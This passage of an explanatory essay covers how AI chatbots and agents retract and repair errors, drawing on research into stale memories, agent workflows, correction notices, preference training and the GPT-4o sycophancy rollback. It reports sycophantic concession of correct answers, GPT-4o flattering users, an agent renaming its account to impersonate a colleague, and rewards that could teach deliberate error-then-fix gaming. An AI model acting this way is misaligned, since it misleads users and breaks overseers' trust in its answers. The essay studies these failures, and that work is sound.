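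A lease conversation with one correction is far easier. In a simpler test with 256 old values in view, GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly. Smaller models are less reliable. When the researchers moved a mention of an old value closer to the question, Qwen2.5-7B gave old values in 36.7% of its answers, up from 14.8%, even though the mention said the value was out of date. GPT-4o made no such errors. Naming the wrong figure in a retraction could therefore occasionally mislead a small model. That is a weak reason to leave the figure out, given how much naming it helps people remember that the answer changed.

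Questions that assume the old answer is still correct are probably a greater risk. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies that an earlier fact no longer holds. In one, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg. In scenarios like this, where a change in one fact undermines another, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the problem 69% of the time when asked directly, but objected only 14% of the time when the question assumed the old fact, as in a request for a bicycle maintenance plan.

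Nobody in those scenarios said outright that the old fact was wrong, so an explicit retraction should be easier for a model to apply. But if the chatbot retracts only the 30 days, nothing in the conversation says that 1 June is wrong. The tenant could then ask "What should I pack first if I'm leaving on 1 June?" and get a packing list instead of a correction. Stating the new leaving date helps both the tenant and the model.

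Models can also withdraw too much. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, asked ten open models to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. The researchers then withdrew the statement that the chosen candidate had priority. The models correctly changed their answer 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest score. But when the chosen candidate also had the highest score, they correctly kept their answer only 46.7% of the time, although they had all answered correctly at first.

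Writing out brief reasoning raised that figure to 74.5%. Instructions to consider the remaining evidence helped much less, adding about three points on average across four sets of problems. These were fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. In the lease example, a chatbot might retract the 30 days and also drop its correct advice to give notice in writing, which never depended on that figure.

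### Saved memories

Some assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next. If an assistant has saved "Notice period: 30 days" and inferred from it "Moving out on 1 June", correcting the first note leaves the second in place. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured the harm this does. They gave an assistant 24 facts, six of them wrong, about invented companies and ports, had it store the conclusions it drew, and later corrected the wrong facts. When an outdated conclusion stayed in memory, the assistant answered 90.7% of related questions correctly. Removing it raised the figure to 99.6%.

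The damage was greater in a second test, in which each answer required looking up several facts in sequence. When a correction had made a saved intermediate answer wrong, GPT-5.6 Luna got 55% of the final questions right, compared with 92% when it had saved no intermediate answers.

Overwriting the old note causes a different problem. *PACMI* (2026), a paper on correcting agents' memories, describes a system that changed a user's home city from Berlin to Singapore and could no longer tell where the user used to live. The tenant may likewise need the old note to explain to the landlord why the first letter gave the date as 1 June. It is better to keep the old note, mark it as withdrawn and leave it out of ordinary answers.

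But the mark has to change how the system uses the withdrawn fact. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems and found that none enforced withdrawals in every case. Some failed to record the withdrawal. Others recorded it but still gave the withdrawn fact to the model, sometimes ranked above its replacement.

A corrected memory can also go wrong again. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent had recorded that it was in the bathroom with a pot containing an unknown substance. It was actually in the kitchen, and the pot was empty. One update corrected the room but not the pot, and the room was wrong again after a later update. A chatbot that has corrected a note about a lease should therefore check the lease again before relying on the note for anything important.

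### Errors in agents' work

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, often using tools, so it can do a lot of work based on an error before anyone notices. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In half the runs, the error entered during the first fifth of the task. Evidence against the error appeared before the failure in 72% of runs, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

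These figures can't show how often agents recover, because the researchers chose only runs that had failed. Another limitation is that an AI model, Claude, annotated the runs and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95. Still, the results suggest that agents can notice a problem without repairing it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which agents reuse a faulty table as if it were correct and patch individual results instead of rechecking their assumptions.

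Some effects of an error are outside the agent's own records. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a case in which an agent in a simulated company had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back. The researchers estimate that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

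Passing work between models doesn't always make errors worse. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which each model revised what earlier ones had written. In chains of three, a score for unsupported or false content fell from 0.422 to 0.272, although factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. But these models' job was to improve the text, and an agent that uses a figure from an earlier step has less reason to question it.

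### Repairing a long task

An agent that discovers an error partway through a long task could work through these steps:

1. Find where the false claim first entered the work, and check the right value against the source.
2. List everything that may depend on it, including later figures, conclusions, saved notes, files and messages.
3. Decide whether each item still holds without the false claim.
4. Redo the items that don't, starting with the earliest, and flag anything that it can't undo.
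5. Tell the user what changed, what still stands and what it couldn't check.

Suppose a charity asks an agent to budget for a three-day course with 40 participants, each paying £180. The agent enters £1,200 for the venue, but that is the price per day. The other costs are £3,000 for a trainer and £1,800 for catering.

| Item | With the error | Corrected | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue hire | £1,200 | £3,600 | Corrects it from the quote |
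| Catering | £1,800 | £1,800 | Leaves it, because it never depended on the venue price |
| Total cost | £6,000 | £8,400 | Recalculates |
| Cost per participant | £150 | £210 | Recalculates |
| Result at a fee of £180 | £1,200 surplus | £1,200 loss | Recalculates and tells the charity |
| Choice of venue (the other costs £4,500) | Cheaper | Still cheaper | Keeps it |
| Email telling a sponsor that no grant is needed | Sent | Now wrong | Drafts a correction for approval |
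| Board paper | Unknown | Unknown | Reports that it can't open the file |

The spreadsheet's formulas will update once the agent corrects the venue price. Numbers pasted in as text won't, and neither will a sentence in the summary such as "the course should make a small surplus". Searching the files for "1,200" would miss that sentence and the £150, and it would also return the surplus, which is the same number by coincidence.

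Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, found a similar weakness when AI models checked draft replies for outdated assumptions. The models caught 44% to 100% of the assumptions that a draft stated or a question presupposed, but only 6% to 38% when the request was open-ended and the assumption usually went unstated. Sun and He recommend also starting from each fact that has changed and checking whether the draft is consistent with it. For the charity, that means asking of every file, "Would this be different if the venue cost £3,600?"

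The second and third steps are separate because many things that used a false claim remain correct. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on memory shared between agents, recommends listing everything that might depend on the claim and then confirming which items the new evidence rules out. In the main experiment by Chae and colleagues, only about a quarter of the conclusions downstream of a corrected fact were wrong afterwards, because many had other support. In their look-up test, nearly all changed. If the venue price in a budget is corrected, almost every total that includes it changes, but a decision such as which venue to book may still hold.

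To list the dependents, the agent needs a record of what it used. *MemTX* (2026), which proposes a repair system for agents' memories, points out that such a system can't repair a conclusion if its source wasn't recorded. The proposed system revokes dependent beliefs, rebuilds summaries, reverses actions where it can and records those it can't, such as a refund that has already gone out.

In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure much like this one on 150 invented shopping, travel and customer-support tasks, using GPT-4o. Their system traced what depended on a faulty memory, kept whatever had independent support and redid the steps that affected the answer. It reached the right answer in 85.3% of cases. Deleting the memories the agent had used and answering again gave the right answer in only 34%.

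Many of the repairs didn't last. When the researchers ran the last request again with the repaired memory, 26.6% of the cases that had been right went wrong. Redoing nearly every step cut this to 7.1% but took about four times as many calls to the model. Fully recalculating the charity's budget takes little work and is clearly worth doing. After a week of work by several agents, redoing everything might make sense only if a remaining error would cause serious harm.

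The researchers also told their system which memories were faulty, as Chae and colleagues told theirs which facts to correct. These results therefore show how well an agent can repair the effects of an error once somebody has found it, and finding it may be the harder part.

After the repair, the agent could report:

"I entered the venue hire as £1,200, but that's the price per day. Three days cost £3,600, so at £180 each you'd lose £1,200 instead of making £1,200. I've corrected the budget and its summary, and the venue is still the cheaper of the two. On Tuesday I emailed your sponsor to say you don't need a grant. I've drafted a correction for you to approve. I couldn't open the board paper, so could you check whether it uses the old figures?"

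### When other AI systems reuse the error

The flatmate might pass the wrong answer on in a renters' forum, where an AI system writing an article about leases could pick it up. Another system could then use that article as a source. Liu's *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) simulated this kind of reuse with 12 facts, each paired with a false version. One fact was that a 2015 NASA briefing about Mars took place in Washington, and the false version put it in Houston.

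Four AI models each ran a separate community of two writers, who produced short articles over five rounds. In every round, each writer received twelve items, including six that gave the false version and two that gave the true one. From the third round, the communities split into two branches. In one, two of the twelve items were articles the AI writers had produced in the previous round, while in the other, outside material replaced those two. Liu counted how many articles in the final round contained the complete false claim, and separately recorded whether they endorsed or rejected it.

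| Final-round articles, out of 96 in each branch | Outside material | Reused AI articles | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.3 (2.1 to 13.5) |
| Contained it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 | +4.2 (−4.2 to 11.5) |
| Endorsed it | 22 | 14 | −8.3 (−22.9 to 6.3) |
| Adopted the true version | 25 | 22 | −3.1 (−9.4 to 3.1) |

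Only the rise in complete false claims is clearly distinguishable from zero. Six of the seven extra articles came from one model, Kimi K2.6, but the other three models already repeated the false claim in 68 of 72 articles, so they had little room for an increase. The totals are high largely because the design supplied three false accounts for every true one. The study is better evidence of how an error can persist than of how much reuse adds to its persistence.

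An error can keep circulating even if no one endorses it, because writers can report a claim without adopting it. One AI-written article said, "Most community posts place the event in Houston", and noted that others said Washington. It didn't endorse Houston, but the next writer could still repeat the error from it. When writers reused AI articles, the number of articles across the four models that mentioned Houston without rejecting it rose from six out of eight to all eight, while the number that endorsed it fell from two to none.

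Liu also removed the false detail from the earlier articles, changing "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location". The edit made almost no difference on the 12 facts. In one run, unrejected errors appeared in 35 of 48 articles without the edit and 36 with it, and in a second run they appeared in 36 either way. The writers could still find the false detail in their other sources.

Both results are evidence against vague corrections. If the flatmate updates the forum post to "some people say 30 days, others say 60", the next writer can still copy the wrong figure. If the post instead says "I said 30 days, but that was wrong. Clause 14 requires 60", anyone who reuses it can at least see which figure to reject. This won't fix copies elsewhere, so whoever posted the error also has to correct it everywhere else they posted it.

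### Telling everyone who got the wrong answer

Suppose the chatbot misread the lease because it tends to miss schedules at the back of long documents. Other tenants will have received wrong notice periods too. The chatbot can't contact them from one conversation, and fixing the model will improve only future answers. Tenants who already have a wrong answer will normally hear about it only if the company tells them.

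Product recalls are a useful model because a recall notice identifies the affected batch and tells owners what to do, such as stop using the product and return it. A chatbot's equivalent would be "If you asked about a notice period between 1 and 20 May and your lease has a schedule at the back, check that schedule before you give notice." But chatbot answers are harder to recall than products, because a model's answers to the same question can vary, so a date range doesn't identify who got a wrong answer.

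When a news agency corrects a story, it has to notify the newspapers that reprinted it, and they have to tell their own readers. AI developers may likewise have to rely on other companies to pass on a retraction, because many people use a model through those companies' products, such as a letting agency's help page. The model's developer may not know who these users are, so it would have to tell the letting agency, which could then contact its tenants.

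To find the affected users, a company would probably need to search private conversations, and the search would make mistakes. Suppose 100,000 people asked about notice periods and 2,000 got a wrong answer. A search that flags 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones would produce 6,700 correction notices. Only 1,800, or 27%, would go to people who had received a wrong answer. The other 4,900 would make people doubt a correct answer. The notice should therefore ask people to check a particular clause instead of telling them their answer was wrong.

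The search also intrudes on people's privacy. They may have uploaded leases, medical letters or contracts without expecting anyone to go through them again, even to help. An email that mentions a planned move could be awkward if a partner or employer sees it. A safer email would say only that there is an update to a conversation from 2 May, and leave the details in the conversation. Anyone who has deleted the conversation would need a public notice instead.

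If a company sent an alert for every wrong answer, people would soon stop opening them. It should send individual alerts only for errors that could do serious harm and that people still have time to put right. For example, it should alert tenants who were given the wrong notice period if they are still planning to move. For an error like a wrong date for a Roman battle, it is usually enough to show a correction the next time the user opens that conversation.

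## What do developers ask of their models, and what does training reward?

Developers influence how a chatbot handles its errors before anyone uses it. They publish rules asking the model to be honest, and they train it by rewarding some replies over others. But when those rewards are based on people's ratings, they can encourage the model to agree with users.

### The written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, though OpenAI acknowledges that they don't yet fully comply. If a user states an opinion, the model "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user". The spec also forbids white lies, so a chatbot shouldn't tell the tenant they were right about the 30 days just to make them feel better.

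Several of the rules in the October 2025 edition apply to the lease:

| Situation | What OpenAI asks for | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant objects without giving a reason | Don't change a stance just to agree | Whether the objection is evidence |
| Glare makes a page unreadable | Ask the user to adjust it or read it aloud | Whether the page is clear enough to rely on |
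| A new answer contradicts an old one | Don't deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding | Whether the two answers conflict |
| The tenant has acted on the advice | Explain the possible side effects of the advice | Which dates, letters and plans used the wrong figure |

The rule on side effects probably covers the tenant's letter, but it is less specific than an instruction to find and redo everything that followed from an error.

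OpenAI also ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. When a model should hedge also depends on the size of the gaps between these outcomes. Suppose they score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A model should then answer confidently if it is more than 50% sure and not answer if it is less than 50% sure, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident wrong answer scores −10 instead, hedging is best whenever the model is between 50% and 92% sure. OpenAI asks models to express more doubt when a mistake would have serious consequences, which has the same effect as a bigger penalty for confident errors.

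These rules are defaults, so a letting agency that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models could instruct it to sound certain. However, OpenAI warns that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies.

OpenAI has since revised the text. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 edition clarifies how models should handle false premises and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The clarification on false premises matters when, for example, a tenant asks what to pack for a move on 1 June but the date is wrong.

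As noted earlier, Anthropic's constitution for Claude rules out deliberately vague answers meant to placate someone, which includes hedging about a known error for that purpose. In its announcement of the constitution, Anthropic also gives models' mistakes as a reason for Claude not to undermine human oversight, but this concerns people correcting the model rather than the model correcting its own answers.

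Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft focuses on human control of very powerful AI and is meant to guide models from 2027, so it can't explain how Microsoft's current models handle errors. Human control also wouldn't be enough to help the tenant, since a chatbot that obeys every instruction can still misread a clause. Microsoft is asking for comments on the draft and could still add detailed rules on retraction.

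### How ratings can reward giving in

Suppose the chatbot has correctly answered 60 days, and the tenant insists on 30. The developer has the model write two replies. One quotes clause 14 and keeps the answer, while the other apologises and switches to 30. A person then picks the reply they think is better. That could be a paid rater who hasn't read the lease, or the tenant, who wants to leave in June, and either could easily prefer the apology.

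People can't compare every pair of replies a model might write, so the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. This reward model gives each reply a score, r. Developers commonly fit the scores to people's choices with this formula:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 60% of raters prefer the concession, it ends up scoring 0.41 higher than the reply that keeps the right answer.

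Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to write replies that score well. There is usually a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. If the model chooses only between these two replies, the best it can do under this scheme is:

odds of conceding after training = odds before × e^(difference in scores ÷ β)

If the model conceded 30% of the time before training and β is 0.1, training raises its odds of conceding from 3:7 to about 25:1. It then concedes 96% of the time, even though four in ten raters wanted it to keep the right answer.

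Real training covers many kinds of question at once and doesn't reach this theoretical optimum. The same process would also amplify a preference for accuracy. If 60% of raters had chosen the reply that quoted the clause, the model would end up conceding less than 1% of the time.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues analysed existing comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. But ratings aren't the only cause of sycophancy, since most of it was already present before any preference training in the small models that Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested.

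Newer evidence supports this. In two of their experiments on quarrels, Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated replies endorsing their behaviour about 9% higher in quality than replies that didn't. Participants also trusted the endorsing model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers therefore have little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy. That may be too pessimistic, because a company can also lose customers when its chatbot's advice turns out badly. However, those losses come later and are harder to trace to a single reply.

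Users' preferences can affect hedging too. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer unnecessary caveats, among other changes, and said the update reflected user feedback. Removing unnecessary caveats is an improvement, but a user reading a confident answer about a lease, for example, can't easily tell whether it omits a necessary one.

### Do people mind losing accuracy?

Naveed and Fain also asked people what they thought of the firm and sycophantic versions of GPT-5.4-mini described earlier. They compared the firm version, which they call "objective", with a mildly sycophantic version, a strongly sycophantic one and one with no special instructions.

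The accuracy figures below come from the test with repeated challenges. Separately, 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policies: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They then rated the chatbot on five-point scales.

| Version | Accuracy after challenges | Respect rating, compared with objective | Satisfaction rating, compared with objective |
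|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | n/a | n/a |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. They also trusted it about half a point less than the default version, which had no special instructions. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default. A developer who looked only at these ratings would see a drawback in making the model firmer, but no benefit in making it more flattering.

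The study can't show that people noticed the loss of accuracy and didn't mind it, because the accuracy scores came from factual questions, while the ratings came from discussions of policies on which people can reasonably disagree. Nobody measured how accurate the chatbots were in those discussions. The instructions also changed the objective version's tone as well as its readiness to agree, so participants may have disliked how it expressed disagreement. If tone was the problem, a developer could make the model warmer without making it less accurate.

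There was one sign that the objective version affected people's thinking. They were less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of their discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the version with no special instructions. The overall difference between the four versions was not quite statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Lower confidence also isn't necessarily good or bad when a question has no agreed answer.

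In a second experiment, 198 other people each used one version of the chatbot to improve two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. The emails were about equally good whichever version people used. Users of the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for users of the version with no special instructions. These emails were easy to write, though, and the chatbot gave only feedback. A sycophantic chatbot could do more damage if a letter's date depended on a clause the user had misread.

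### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

On 2 May, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which explained what had gone wrong. The company had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and had also made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

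The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the users who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on users' approval, which the new reward had also encouraged the model to seek.

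OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the changes to be subtle. It announced the withdrawal on 29 April and published the longer account later. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release.

This was an explicit retraction of the model, since OpenAI named the fault and took responsibility for it. But users can't learn from a public post which advice to reconsider. Someone whose reckless business plan ChatGPT had praised would have had to read about the problem and connect it to that praise themselves.

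A second withdrawal depended less on testers' impressions. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after release because automated monitoring had found an increase in flagged content. Such monitoring can detect only faults that a company has already decided to look for.

Anthropic reports using a classifier to look for sycophancy in real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude maintained its positions when challenged. A test of retraction would also have to check whether those positions were right.

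### Training a model to retract honestly

One method is to train a model on examples of the behaviour. Yang and Jia trained small models to withdraw wrong answers and keep right ones, and the models became better at choosing which answers to retract, at least on questions like those in their training.

Training needs both kinds of example. A model trained only on examples that start with a wrong answer could get them all right by always apologising, and one trained only on right answers followed by an objection could do so by never changing its answer. The examples should also use the same objections for right and wrong answers, so that the model has to check the lease instead of learning that "Are you sure?" means it was wrong.

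Researchers have tried more targeted methods, including two that Naveed and Fain cite. Chen and colleagues (2024) retrained only the small part of a model that contributed most to sycophancy. Beigi and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to improve how it reasons before it answers under pressure. Both aimed to reduce sycophancy, but honest retraction also requires a model to admit its real errors.

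A developer using reinforcement learning has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a model earns one point for retracting a wrong answer or keeping a right one. It loses c points for giving up a right answer and d points for keeping a wrong one. It then does best by retracting whenever it thinks the chance that its answer is wrong is greater than:

(1 + c) / (2 + c + d)

| Penalty for giving up a right answer (c) | Penalty for keeping a wrong answer (d) | The model should retract if the chance of error is above |
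|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 83% |
| 1 | 9 | 17% |

With the second set of penalties, the model retracts too rarely, and keeps telling the tenant that the notice period is 30 days even if it estimates an 80% chance that this is wrong. With the third, it retracts too readily, and withdraws a notice period of 60 days even if it estimates an 80% chance that this is right.

The choice of penalties matters much less if the model rereads the lease first. A legible clause should move the model's estimate close to 0% or 100%, where all three sets of penalties lead to the same decision. Rewarding a model for checking the source is therefore probably safer than looking for the right balance between firmness and flexibility.

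The developer also has to decide what counts as a successful retraction. If training rewards the words "I was wrong", the model can get the reward by apologising while leaving 1 June in the letter. A better reward would depend on whether the date changes to 1 July. A corrected error should also get a smaller reward than an answer that was right the first time. Otherwise training doesn't discourage the error, and the model might even learn to make mistakes that it can then correct.

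Developers need a way to judge which answers are wrong, and human raters often can't tell. *Features as Rewards*, the 2026 paper on training models to fix their own factual errors, uses signals from inside the model as the reward. This removes the influence of raters' preference for agreement, but training then depends on how well those signals track the truth. Yang and Jia's probe was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones on new questions, so a reward based on similar signals could teach a model to keep some errors and withdraw some correct answers.

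Written rules can also supply part of the reward. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, including to generate synthetic data and rank responses. Under a rule against placating users, the reply that quotes clause 14 could rank higher than the apology, even if most users would have preferred the apology. How well this works depends on whether the ranking system can identify the correct reply.

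Developers can also improve human ratings by giving raters the evidence. A rater who sees clause 14 beside the two replies is much less likely to choose the one that switches to 30 days. For some questions, a company could ask the user to rate the reply again later. On 2 May the tenant can rate only how the reply sounds, but by July they will know whether the landlord accepted the notice. Fewer people would respond, and the company would have to wait two months, but the later ratings would be a better guide to which reply had helped.
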